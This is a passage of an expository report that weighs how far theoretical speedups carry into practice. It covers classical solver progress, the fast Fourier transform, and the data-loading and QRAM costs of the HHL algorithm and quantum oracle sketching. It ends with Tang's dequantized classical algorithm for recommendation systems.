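Experts have reached a similar view about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for a basic form of this problem takes exponential time on its hardest inputs. Some researchers then discussed whether a version of the new algorithm could help in practice, and Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that it "will never beat" conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind the standard solvers. When such a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and adds a rule against repeating them. Formulas from industry often have enough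 structure that a few of these rules eliminate a huge number of possibilities. Fortnow gives no benchmark for the prediction, but it is reasonable because developers have tuned these solvers on real formulas for decades.

### How often growth rates improve

These cases could be unusual, so it helps to know how often better growth rates have brought large gains. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, each containing the algorithms for one problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it had a better worst-case growth rate than its predecessors.

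Sherry and Thompson calculated annual rates of improvement for 110 algorithm families and compared them with the growth in chip performance. Around half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one. For the rest, the rate depended heavily on problem size.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
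|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family overtakes hardware only when the problem size reaches about a trillion. For matrices, size means the number of entries, so a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a size of 1 million.

Some of the fastest improvement in algorithms has been for the problem of finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. The first algorithm, in 1977, took n^3 steps for a list of n numbers, and by 1982 there was one that took n steps. For a million numbers, this reduces the work from 10^18 steps to 10^6.

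The rates ignore constant factors, so they could be far too optimistic if faster algorithms usually had larger constants. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing fuller step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found virtually no systematic increase in the constants. Galactic algorithms therefore seem to be exceptions among textbook problems. But Sherry and Thompson acknowledge that more complex algorithms may have larger constants and also be harder to reconstruct, so increases may be more common in the missing 35%.

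### A better growth rate that people use

The fast Fourier transform is one of the great practical successes of a better growth rate. A Fourier transform takes n measurements of a signal, such as a sound recording, and calculates the strength of n frequencies. Each result is a weighted sum of all the measurements:

X(k) = x(0) + x(1)·w^k + x(2)·w^(2k) + … + x(n−1)·w^((n−1)k)

where w is a complex number whose n-th power is 1 and whose (n/2)-th power is −1. Calculating all n sums directly takes n^2 multiplications.

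In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that splits the measurements into the even-numbered and odd-numbered ones. If E(k) and O(k) are the transforms of these two halves, then

X(k) = E(k) + w^k·O(k)

X(k + n/2) = E(k) − w^k·O(k)

Each product w^k·O(k) is used in two results, so joining the halves takes only n/2 multiplications. Splitting the data repeatedly until single measurements remain takes log₂ n rounds, so the total is (n/2)·log₂ n multiplications. For about a million measurements, that is 10 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

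The method needs fewer multiplications even for very small n, and it takes the same number of steps for every signal of a given length. Engineers already had long signals to analyse. So almost all of the theoretical saving carried over to practice, unlike the ellipsoid method's.

Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists an October 2026 result on exact Fourier transforms that take fewer than n log n steps. Any method has to read all n measurements, and log₂ n is only about 20 when n is a million, so even a perfect algorithm would gain much less than the 1965 algorithm did.

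### Gains measured on real problems

Solver developers have measured progress by running old and new solvers on the same problems. Bixby, who helped create the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, compared versions of CPLEX on linear programs, taking the fastest of three algorithms for each problem. Koch, Berthold and colleagues later measured progress across several solvers in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022). Both also studied mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

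| Measurement | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, linear programs, 1988–2004 | 3,300 times | 1,600 times | about 66% |
| Bixby, mixed-integer programs, 1991–2007 | 29,000 times | not included | about 90% |
| Koch and colleagues, linear programs, 2001–2020 | 9 times | 20 times | about 12% |
| Koch and colleagues, mixed-integer programs, 2001–2020 | 50 times | 20 times | about 22% |

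The annual rates are calculated from the totals and depend heavily on the period chosen. Bixby reported in 2012 that the standard algorithms for linear programs had hardly improved since 2004, and Gurobi (2017) repeated the point. Koch and colleagues warn that their averages have a very high variance and considerably underestimate algorithmic progress, because new programs solve within seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time.

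Better growth rates explain little of the progress on mixed-integer programs, for which nobody has a polynomial algorithm. The largest single gain in Bixby's test, a factor of more than 10, came in 1998, after CPLEX's developers set out to add as many ideas as possible from thirty years of research that commercial programs had mostly ignored. Many of these ideas were cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones. Theorists did much of this research, but it was useful because it worked well on real problems, which did not depend on a better worst-case bound.

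For linear programs, the causes are harder to separate. Some of the factor of 3,300 is due to barrier methods, which descend from Karmarkar's polynomial-time result. But Bixby also credits better rules for choosing edges in the simplex method and faster handling of matrices that are mostly zeros.

Google's PDLP, a more recent solver, shows how much engineering can contribute. Google Research's *Scaling up linear programming with PDLP* explains that simplex and barrier methods both run into memory limits on very large problems because they have to factorise large matrices. PDLP only needs to multiply matrices by vectors. It starts from a known method with weaker guarantees for high-accuracy answers than barrier methods have. *PDLP* (Applegate, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) made that method practical with enhancements such as rescaling the problem, adjusting the step size and restarting the search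 at good moments.

### Whether these samples are typical

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) gathers data on satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning to inform forecasts of how fast an advanced AI could improve. Progress in these areas was usually incremental, and gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

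Grace warns that people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast. In satisfiability competitions between 2007 and 2011, the best time on industrial and handcrafted formulas fell by an average of 19% a year. Another researcher had picked formulas in hindsight to illustrate rapid progress, and the time for one of those fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, an average speedup of more than fivefold a year. Hardware may account for part of that speedup, but most of the difference probably comes from how the examples were chosen.

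Sherry and Thompson's sample is less vulnerable to this problem because it includes families that never improved, but they measure only worst-case growth rates. By their criterion, replacing the simplex method with the ellipsoid method would be one of the transformative improvements, although it would have made solvers much slower. The 29,000-fold gain in CPLEX would not count at all.

Sherry and Thompson suggest that better algorithms have been particularly important in machine learning because its datasets are so large. Their data give only weak support for this, because the data exclude approximate methods, which include the usual ways of training neural networks. They also exclude improvements that only save memory or spread work across more processors.

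The textbook rates also include many early gains over brute-force methods. In the 1970s, researchers improved the growth rates of 34% of the families known by then, and the share fell in later decades. The problems in OpenAI's announcements are mostly old ones that specialists have studied intensively, and people who need practical answers to some of them already have software tuned to their own inputs. For such problems, Sherry and Thompson's median rates are probably too optimistic a forecast of practical gains. A result deserves a higher estimate if existing methods take close to their worst-case time on the inputs people have, or if the new algorithm beats them on a collection of real problems assembled before the algorithm existed.

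## Counting the cost of loading data and reading out answers

Reading the data and writing out the answer usually take a linear programming solver little time compared with the calculation, but in a quantum algorithm these steps can take far longer than the calculation. The best-studied example is an algorithm for solving systems of linear equations, which many proposals for quantum machine learning use as a component.

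### The HHL algorithm

We can write a system of N linear equations as Ax = b, where A is a matrix, b is a known list of N numbers (a vector) and x is the vector to find. A classical computer needs at least N steps just to write down x. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) describes a quantum algorithm, called HHL after its inventors, whose running time grows only with the logarithm of N.

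HHL uses the eigenvectors of A, which are vectors that A stretches or shrinks without turning them. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue, λ. To solve the equations, you write b as a sum of eigenvectors and divide each one by its eigenvalue. For example, take

0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ = 1

0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ = 0

This matrix has the eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5. The right-hand side, (1, 0), is half of the first plus half of the second. Dividing each term by its eigenvalue gives x = 0.5(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (1.5, −0.5).

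HHL does this with quantum states, which physicists write in the form |b⟩:

1. Prepare |b⟩, a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of b.
2. Apply the matrix as a time evolution, e^(iAt). This rotates the phase of each eigenvector's part of the state at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. In the example, the (1, 1) part rotates twice as fast as the (1, −1) part.
3. Run the evolution for many different times in superposition. A standard routine called phase estimation uses this to write each part's eigenvalue into some extra qubits.
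4. Rotate one more qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is C/λ, where C is a constant small enough to keep C/λ from exceeding 1. Then undo step 3.
5. Measure that qubit. If the result is 1, the remaining qubits are in the state |x⟩, whose amplitudes are proportional to the solution. If it is 0, start again.

With C = 0.5, the last step succeeds five times out of eight in the example. Measuring |x⟩ then gives the first position 90% of the time and the second 10%, because 1.5² is nine times 0.5². These frequencies show that x₁ is three times x₂ in magnitude, but not that the two have opposite signs.

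Ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, HHL takes log(N)·s²·κ²/ε steps, where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A and ε is the error in |x⟩. The condition number κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. It is squared because a small eigenvalue takes a long evolution to measure accurately and also makes step 5 fail more often. The conjugate gradient method, a standard classical algorithm, takes about N·s·√κ·log(1/ε) steps when all the eigenvalues are positive.

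The table compares the two formulas for a billion equations with ten nonzero entries per row and an error of 1%. The HHL column gives the number of steps needed to prepare |x⟩ once, excluding the steps needed to load the data.

| Condition number κ | HHL | Conjugate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^11 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^9 | 7 × 10^11 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^12 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^12 |

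An exponential advantage in N can disappear at a fixed N if the matrix has a large condition number. Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence on precision*, later reduced the dependence on precision from 1/ε to a power of log(1/ε). Their improvement applies to preparing |x⟩, but estimating a number from that state still takes repeated runs.

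HHL's speedup is probably real for some systems. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum computation can be written as a linear system of this kind, so a classical algorithm that always matched HHL could also simulate any quantum computer efficiently. Few researchers believe such an algorithm exists. But the systems in this proof are very artificial.

### Aaronson's four conditions

Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, an essay that *Nature Physics* published in April 2015 as *Read the fine print* (2015), lists four conditions for an exponential speedup from HHL:

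1. The computer must be able to prepare |b⟩ quickly.
2. It must be able to apply the time evolution quickly. This is possible if A has few nonzero entries per row and the computer can look up their positions and values quickly.
3. The condition number must be small.
4. The user must need only limited statistical information about x, such as the positions of any very large entries.

The exponential speedup disappears if any one of these adds running time that grows like a fixed power of N. For a billion equations, even the square root of N is about 32,000, while log₂ N is about 30.

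Storing the entries of b in fast memory does not guarantee that |b⟩ can be prepared quickly. Suppose one entry is 1 and all the others are 0. Preparing |b⟩ then amounts to finding that entry, which takes on the order of √N lookups for a quantum computer that can only look up entries. The entries therefore have to be fairly similar in size, unless the memory also stores something like running totals of their squares.

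Aaronson points out that later quantum algorithms for clustering, classification and data fitting inherit many of these conditions. Each application also has to compete with the best classical algorithm for the same restricted problem, which may be much easier than solving an arbitrary linear system.

### A vector with a billion entries

Thirty qubits can hold a vector with about a billion entries, but loading it takes many gates. According to *From Bits to Qubits* (Zhang, Rattew and colleagues, 2026), a review of data-loading methods, the best known method for an arbitrary vector on n qubits uses about (11/12)·2^n two-qubit gates. No method that uses only those n qubits can use fewer than about half of 2^n. For 30 qubits, that is 980 million gates and 540 million gates respectively, so better circuit design can reduce the gate count by at most about 45%.

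Loading can take on the order of 30 rounds if the computer runs many gates at once. But this requires about a billion qubits instead of 30, and the total number of gates is still around a billion.

A classical program can load its data once and keep it, but a quantum computer has to prepare |b⟩ again for every repetition, because measurement destroys the state and an unknown quantum state can't be copied. HHL needs about κ repetitions, so loading takes on the order of 10^11 gates when κ is 100. This reduces its advantage in the table from a factor of about 220 to about 6, even if a quantum gate is as fast as a classical step. All of this work produces only one copy of |x⟩. Estimating a summary number to within 1% takes about 10,000 copies with ordinary measurements, or about 100 uses of the algorithm with a more advanced technique, and either is enough to make the quantum method slower than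 the classical one.

Reading out all of x is worse. If the entries have similar sizes, each position comes up about once in a billion runs. Seeing every position 100 times, which gives their sizes to within about 5%, takes 10^11 runs. Finding their signs would need further measurements.

### Problems that avoid these costs

Some questions need only one number from the solution. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives the example of a solution whose entries are all 1 or −1, where the user wants to know the fraction f that are −1. One way to estimate f is to test whether |x⟩ matches a state with equal amplitudes, which succeeds with probability (1 − 2f)². If f is 20%, the test succeeds 36% of the time, and 10,000 runs give f to within about 0.2 percentage points, whatever the value of N. Telling 20% from 80% requires a second test, since both give the same probability. This approach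 avoids reading out every entry of x, but the computer still has to load b.

Loading can be fast when a short formula generates the data. In 2013 Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse applied HHL to calculating how objects scatter electromagnetic waves, as in radar. For objects with regular shapes, a quantum computer can calculate the entries of A and b as it needs them, and the user wants only a few properties of the solution. In 2015 Aaronson called this the only attempt so far to work out an application of HHL from start to finish. Even in this case, Clader and colleagues couldn't rule out a classical algorithm that is nearly as fast.

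A small input can also describe a much larger object. Aaronson's example is an algorithm that counts holes of different dimensions in a cloud of n points. Its input is the n(n−1)/2 distances between the points, but it works with a superposition of up to 2^n groups of points. For 60 points, that means 1,770 distances and up to about 10^18 groups. However, preparing the superposition takes on the order of √(2^n/S) steps, where S is the number of groups that meet the algorithm's criterion for closeness. If only a million of the 10^18 groups meet it, the preparation takes about a million steps.

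Vectors that are mostly zeros also take relatively few gates to load. Loading 1,000 nonzero entries into a vector of a billion takes on the order of 6,000 gates, according to Zhang and colleagues' formula. A classical computer can also store those 1,000 entries easily, so any quantum advantage has to come from the calculation that follows.

Loading adds no time if the data are already quantum. Harrow and colleagues suggest using HHL inside a larger quantum algorithm, where another part, which could be a simulation of a molecule, produces |b⟩. Most machine learning data, such as text, photographs and customer records, are neither quantum nor the output of a short formula, so they have to be loaded the slow way.

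### Quantum memory

Many proposed algorithms assume a device called quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up stored classical data in superposition. If the computer supplies a superposition of addresses i with amplitudes αᵢ, one query attaches the stored value xᵢ to each address:

Σ αᵢ|i⟩|0⟩ → Σ αᵢ|i⟩|xᵢ⟩

Giovannetti, Lloyd and Maccone proposed a design in 2008 in which the memory cells sit at the ends of a branching tree. A billion cells need 30 levels of branches. Each address qubit sets a switch at one level to left, right or a superposition of both, and a signal follows the switches to the data and back. The device then resets the switches so that no trace of the address remains in them.

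Ordinary memory takes less work to use because each request follows a single path. A query to a quantum random access memory (QRAM) with a billion cells may address all of them in superposition. The control system can't skip unused branches, because finding out which ones are in use would destroy the superposition. If every switch needs a laser pulse or an error check, each query requires about a billion of these operations.

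Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, call such a memory "active" and argue that its control hardware could often solve the original problem by itself. Error correction would require roughly one classical processor for every few qubits, so a billion memory cells would need on the order of a billion processors. Many quantum algorithms for linear algebra apply a polynomial of some degree k to a matrix. Jaques and Rattew prove that a general quantum algorithm for this needs at least on the order of k queries. The classical processors can do the same job with k matrix-vector multiplications, and by sharing the work they can finish each multiplication in about the time of one query. They also produce the whole answer in readable form.

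Jaques and Rattew found an exception to this argument, a possible quantum advantage for sparse matrices if wire length matters but signals travel instantly. They consider this probably the least realistic of their scenarios. They also accept that small quantum memories are useful. Some algorithms for chemistry and factoring look up precomputed values in tables of roughly 2^15 to 2^25 bits, and their published resource estimates already include a term proportional to the size of the table.

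A "passive" QRAM would avoid most of the control overhead because the signal would travel through it without intervention, as light passes through a fixed arrangement of mirrors. Dalzell, Gilyén and colleagues (2025), in *A distillation-teleportation protocol for fault-tolerant QRAM*, write that nothing rules this out in theory, but that no proposal for building one is fully convincing. Correcting errors throughout the QRAM instead looks extremely demanding. They cite an estimate that querying 8 gigabytes this way would take quadrillions of physical qubits, or tens of thousands per stored bit.

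Their own protocol connects a noisy passive memory to an error-corrected computer. The computer prepares several imperfect copies of a query result and combines them into a better one, which it uses in the calculation. This leaves an error that another query can correct, but only after a classical computer has rewritten the whole table. With 30 address qubits there are 30 rounds, so one query takes at least 3 × 10^10 classical operations. Parallel processors could share this work, but the total still grows with the size of the memory.

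Researchers are also trying to reduce the overhead of error correction. Singal and Smith (2025), in *Heterogeneously error-corrected QRAMs*, give some qubits more protection than others. *Error-Corrected QRAM Queries with One-Fault-Tolerant CSWAP Gates* (2026) proposes a code that exploits the limited set of states that a correctly working tree can be in. Zhang and colleagues see most promise in a memory whose overhead grows with its size, but too slowly to matter much in practice. That seems a more realistic goal than eliminating the growth. An algorithm that needs a large QRAM with low overhead depends on hardware that nobody has built yet, and *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) lists this among the main obstacles to quantum deep learning.

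### Loading data one sample at a time

In April 2026, Haimeng Zhao and colleagues proposed quantum oracle sketching, a method that doesn't need QRAM, in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*. An oracle is an operation that gives an algorithm access to data in superposition, and each use of it is a query. The method builds every query from a stream of ordinary data samples and discards each sample after using it.

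Suppose the data assign a 0 or a 1 to each of N positions, and the algorithm needs an oracle that flips the sign of the amplitude at every position with a 1. Flipping a sign is the same as rotating the phase by 180°. The samples arrive in random order, and each gives one position and its value. If the value is 1, the computer rotates the phase at that position by

180° × N/M

where M is the total number of samples. Each position comes up about M/N times, so the small rotations add up to about 180°. With 1,000 positions and 100,000 samples, each rotation is 1.8°. A position comes up about 100 times, give or take 10, so its total rotation is 180°, give or take 18°.

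The randomness of the samples damages the quantum state much less than usual here because each rotation affects only one position, which stops errors from building up across positions. Zhao and colleagues prove that on the order of N/ε samples are enough for one query with error ε. For general random rotations, the known bounds require N²/ε samples, which would remove any advantage.

An algorithm that makes Q queries needs each of them to be Q times more accurate, so the total is

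number of samples ≈ N·Q²/ε

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can avoid the factor of Q². For a billion positions, 100 queries and an error of 1%, the formula gives 10^15 samples, ignoring constants. At a billion samples a second, that takes nearly 12 days. A classical computer with enough memory to store the samples would find almost every value within about 2 × 10^10 samples, or 20 seconds at the same rate.

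They read out answers with classical shadows, a technique that builds a compact classical summary from random measurements of many copies of a quantum state. Their version keeps the signs that a classifier needs. A classical computer can then use the summary to make predictions for any number of new items without the quantum computer, as long as each item has few nonzero features.

### An exponential saving in memory

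The main results are six theorems about three tasks. For each task, the quantum computer needs roughly N samples, and its size grows only as a power of a logarithm.

| Theorems | Task | Classical memory that is too small |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Estimate one summary number from the solution of N linear equations | N^0.99 |
| 3 and 4 | Learn from N labelled items with D features to predict the label of a new one | D^0.99 |
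| 5 and 6 | Find the direction in which N items with D features vary most, and place a new item along it | D^0.99 |

Theorems 1, 3 and 5 show that, when the data are fixed, a classical machine with no more than the listed memory can't do the task with the same number of samples, however long it computes. Theorems 2, 4 and 6 cover data that keep changing while the right answer stays about the same. The limited classical machine then needs superpolynomially many samples, a number that grows faster than any fixed power of N. Any constant below 1 can replace the exponent 0.99.

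The proof works by counting how much information a small memory can carry forward. Zhao and colleagues construct problems in which each useful fact is spread over a block of N noisy samples, so the machine has to remember part of one block while it reads the next. With S bits of memory, it can carry at most S bits from each block to the next, or about S·M/N bits over M samples. If the answer requires Q_C bits of information, S must be at least about N·Q_C/M. Replacing M with the quantum computer's N·Q² samples gives

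S ≥ Q_C/Q²

If Q_C is a billion and the quantum algorithm makes 100 queries, the classical machine needs at least 100,000 bits, ignoring constants. If the quantum algorithm needs √Q_C queries, the bound falls to one bit, so this proof requires a more than quadratic saving in queries.

Unlike most claims of quantum advantage, these theorems don't depend on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard for classical computers. However, they apply only to suitable data. For example, the linear systems must be sparse and have a small condition number, and the method for finding the main direction of variation needs a reasonable first guess. The lower bounds come from specially constructed problems, so they don't prove that every real dataset of this kind needs a large classical memory.

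The theorems do not show a speedup over a classical computer that can store the data. Zhao and colleagues say that a classical machine with memory on the order of N would take a comparable time to run, and may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. For fixed data, the memory saving is proved, but even the speedup over machines with little memory is only relative to the best known classical algorithms.

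To see how much memory quantum oracle sketching might save on real data, researchers compared it with classical algorithms on film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and on measurements of gene activity (RNA) in individual blood cells. The tasks for each dataset were to classify the items, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, and to find the main direction of variation among them. The researchers estimated that quantum oracle sketching would need fewer than 60 logical (error-corrected) qubits. Classical programs that store the whole dataset needed about a million times as many units of memory, and classical streaming programs with similar accuracy needed about 10,000 times as many.

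These comparisons count one logical qubit as one stored number. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which fits easily on a phone. The streaming programs would need about 2.4 megabytes. Zhao and colleagues also allowed every algorithm as many samples and as much time as it needed. They predicted the quantum results from the method's proven accuracy instead of simulating the full circuits. The simulations support the claim about memory, but they give no reason to expect a faster or cheaper film-review classifier.

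The saving would matter more for data too large to store. Zhao and colleagues mention particle colliders and radio telescopes, which produce enormous amounts of data in each run. They also suggest that a few hundred logical qubits could outperform even extremely large classical systems, if one ignores running time. But the method has to read at least about N samples, so running time limits its use. At a billion samples a second, reading 10^18 samples takes about 32 years.

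### A practical test with DNA sequences

*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examines what running the method would require. The quantum state has to stay intact for the whole stream, including the time spent waiting for samples to arrive. The computer also has to let each new sample control a calculation that is already running. Most current quantum computers instead accept a finished circuit, run it and return the results.

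Markidis therefore tested an offline version, in which a classical computer first collects the samples and then builds them into a circuit. This version performs the same quantum operations but loses the proven memory saving, because the classical computer has to store a description of the circuit.

The test used 32 artificial DNA sequences, made by mutating four parent sequences. The task was to match each sequence to another with the same parent by comparing how often four-letter strings appeared. In a simulation without hardware errors, 8,192 samples gave 99% accuracy with one use of the oracle, although the sequences contained 16,288 such strings. With eight uses, 16,384 samples gave more than 98%. An application can therefore work well before the oracle is very accurate, which is encouraging for data with clear patterns.

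The circuits were much less practical, and Markidis concludes that they are too deep for current devices. Markidis compiled a smaller version with eight sequences and 512 positions, which needs only nine qubits. For 1,024 samples, the circuit was about 1.09 million layers of gates deep. Combining repeated rotations at the same position reduced this to about 418,000 layers for one use of the oracle and 962,000 for eight.

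Each sample took about 1,000 two-qubit gates in the uncombined circuit, because picking out one position in a superposition involves all nine qubits. Better compilation could greatly reduce this number. Zhang and colleagues give about 12n two-qubit gates for a similar operation on n qubits, assuming plenty of spare qubits and direct connections between all of them. That is roughly 110 gates for nine qubits and 360 for 30. At 360 gates per sample, the 10^15 samples in the earlier example would still take about 4 × 10^17 gates. Zhao and colleagues expect that many of these gates could run in parallel, since the order of the rotations mostly doesn't matter, but they leave a full estimate of the running time to future work.

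## Looking for the strongest classical rival

Even if loading the data takes no time, a quantum algorithm still has to beat the best classical algorithm for the same task, and sometimes nobody has looked hard for a good classical algorithm. In the best-known case, a 2016 quantum algorithm for recommending products seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. Two years later, an 18-year-old found a classical algorithm whose running time grows almost as slowly as the quantum algorithm's.

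### Recommendations from a low-rank matrix

An online shop can describe its customers' tastes with a preference matrix, which has a row for each of its m customers and a column for each of its n products. An entry is 1 if the customer would like the product and 0 otherwise. The shop knows only some of the entries, because each customer has tried only some of the products. To recommend a product to a customer, it has to find a 1 among the unknown entries in that customer's row.

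This would be hopeless if tastes were arbitrary. *Quantum Recommendation Systems* (Kerenidis and Prakash, 2016) makes the usual assumption that most people belong to a small number of types. If every row is a weighted mix of the same k typical rows, the matrix has rank k. Real preference matrices fit this description only approximately. The paper considers a company with about 100 million users and a million products, and a matrix of rank at most 100. The full matrix would have 10^14 entries, but 100 typical rows and 100 weights per user are only about 10^10 numbers.

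The usual way to find typical rows is the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into patterns called singular vectors. Each pattern here gives every product a score, and its singular value measures how much of the data it accounts for. Keeping only the k patterns with the largest singular values gives the best rank-k approximation, which also fills in missing entries. If people who liked three particular films usually liked a fourth, the approximation gives the fourth film a high score for a new customer who liked the other three.

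Classical systems usually calculate the patterns in advance, which takes time polynomial in m and n. When a customer arrives, the system combines the customer's row with the stored patterns in about nk steps. For a million products (n) and a rank (k) of 100, that is 100 million steps, or a tenth of a second at a billion steps a second. An exponential speedup could therefore save at most that tenth of a second per recommendation, plus a share of the preparation time.

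### The quantum algorithm

Kerenidis and Prakash noticed that the shop doesn't need all million scores. It needs one product with a high score, and measuring a quantum state can supply one. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Load the customer's known preferences into a quantum state.
2. Use phase estimation, the routine that HHL also relies on, to attach an estimated singular value to each pattern in the state.
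3. Mark the patterns whose singular values are above a threshold and measure the mark. If the result is "below", start again. Otherwise only the large patterns remain.
4. Measure the state to get a product. A product with twice the score of another comes up four times as often.

The estimates in step 2 are not exact, so the threshold is slightly imprecise. *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes the algorithm as keeping patterns within a range that starts a little below the threshold.

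The number of steps grows as a power of k and a power of log(mn). For the company with 10^14 entries, log₂(mn) is only about 47. Unlike HHL, the algorithm does not need a small condition number. It also answers the shop's original question, which requires only one sampled product. Preskill (2018), in *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond*, called it a significant speedup for a real-world application, but pointed out that nobody had a convincing argument that a classical computer could not do the same.

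Scott Aaronson asked Ewin Tang, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, to prove that no fast classical algorithm existed. He recalls in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* that this had seemed obvious to him, since the quantum algorithm used phase estimation, which is also central to Shor's factoring algorithm. Tang spent a year trying to prove it and then discovered that it was false. Before the result went online, Tang spent four hours presenting it to and answering questions from a group of experts that included Kerenidis and Prakash.

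### Sample-and-query access

The classical algorithm in Tang (2018), *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, uses the binary tree that Kerenidis and Prakash had designed for loading quantum states. For the vector x = (2, 4, 1, 2), the bottom level holds the square and sign of each entry, and each number above is the sum of the two below it.

| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
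| Top | 25 |
| Middle | 20 and 5 |
| Bottom | 4, 16, 1 and 4 |

A quantum computer with QRAM can use these sums to set the amplitudes of |x⟩, and a classical computer can use them to draw an entry at random with probability proportional to the entry's square. The classical computer starts at the top, goes left with probability 20/25, and then picks the second entry with probability 16/20. The chance of drawing the second entry is therefore 20/25 × 16/20, or 64%, which is also the chance of getting the second position by measuring |x⟩. A tree for a billion entries has about 30 levels, so each draw takes about 30 steps.

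Sample-and-query access to a vector is the ability to do three things quickly:

- look up any entry
- draw an entry with probability proportional to its square
- find the vector's length in the geometric sense, which is the square root of the sum of the squares (here 5)

For a matrix, it means this access to every row and to the list of row lengths. A program that can only do lookups might need up to a billion steps to find one large entry among a billion zeros, while a single draw from the tree finds it.

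In 2018 Tang proposed that quantum algorithms that start from prepared states should be compared with classical algorithms that have sample-and-query access to the same data. Tang calls a quantum algorithm "dequantized" in *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* if a classical algorithm with this access can do the same job with at most a polynomial slowdown.

### Estimating an inner product

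The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it can measure how similar two customers' tastes are. For x = (2, 4, 1, 2) and y = (4, 4, 2, 2), the inner product is 8 + 16 + 2 + 4 = 30. Tang estimates it by drawing a position i from the tree for x and calculating 25·yᵢ/xᵢ, where 25 is the squared length of x.

| Position | x | y | Chance of drawing it | Estimate |
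|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16% | 50 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 64% | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4% | 50 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 16% | 25 |

The estimate is 50 in 20% of draws and 25 in the other 80%, so its average is exactly 30. A single draw is typically off by 10, and the average of N draws is typically off by 10/√N, or about 1 with 100 draws.

For four entries this is a waste of effort. But the typical error is never more than ‖x‖·‖y‖/√N, where ‖x‖ is the length of x, and this limit is the same for vectors with a billion entries. The method does poorly when the inner product is small compared with the two lengths. For vectors that point in random directions, Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice*, expect the number of draws needed for a given percentage error to grow in proportion to the number of entries. Calculating the inner product exactly would then be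 just as quick.

### Tang's algorithm

To recommend a product, Tang's algorithm does the following:

1. It draws q rows of the matrix, with probabilities proportional to their squared lengths.
2. It draws q columns. For each one, it picks one of the chosen rows at random and draws an entry from that row.
3. It takes the q-by-q matrix where the chosen rows and columns cross, and rescales it so that unlikely choices count for more. It then finds this small matrix's singular value decomposition and keeps the patterns above the threshold.
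4. Each large pattern of the full matrix is now approximately a weighted sum of the chosen rows. The algorithm stores the weights but doesn't write out the patterns, because that would take n steps for each one.
5. It estimates the inner product of the customer's row with each chosen row. Combining these estimates with the stored weights gives a new set of q weights. The customer's predicted scores are the sum of the chosen rows with these new weights.
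6. It draws a product with probability proportional to the square of its predicted score.

The number q depends on the rank and the required accuracy, but not on the number of users or products. A small sample is enough because a low-rank matrix is repetitive. If the users belong to ten types, a suitable sample of users contains nearly all the information about what each type likes.

Step 6 has to draw from a list of scores that the algorithm has never calculated, and it does this by rejection sampling. It picks one of the weighted rows, with probability proportional to its squared length, and draws a product j from that row. It then accepts j with probability

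(sum of the weighted entries at j)² / (q × sum of their squares)

and otherwise tries again. Suppose there are two rows, with weighted entries of 3 and 1 at product j. The predicted score is 4, and the algorithm accepts j with probability 16/(2 × 10), or 80%. If the entries are 3 and −3, the score is zero and it always rejects j. Each attempt takes only about q lookups. Heavy cancellation between rows would mean many attempts, but Tang proves a limit on this that does not depend on the number of products.

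Steps 1 to 4 are a variant of a method that Alan Frieze, Ravindran Kannan and Santosh Vempala published in 1998. Tang writes that researchers had known the hard part of the algorithm for many years, but had not noticed that they could use it to draw a recommendation without writing out a whole row. The quantum algorithm had seemed exponentially faster partly because its task was less demanding than reconstructing the matrix, which classical researchers had mostly been trying to do.

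Tang's method also shares the quantum algorithm's assumptions about the data, some of which are unrealistic. Both assume that the shop knows a constant fraction of the preference matrix. With a million products, even 10% would mean knowing each customer's opinion of 100,000 of them. The matrix completion methods that companies use can work with a far smaller fraction.

### Extending the result to other algorithms

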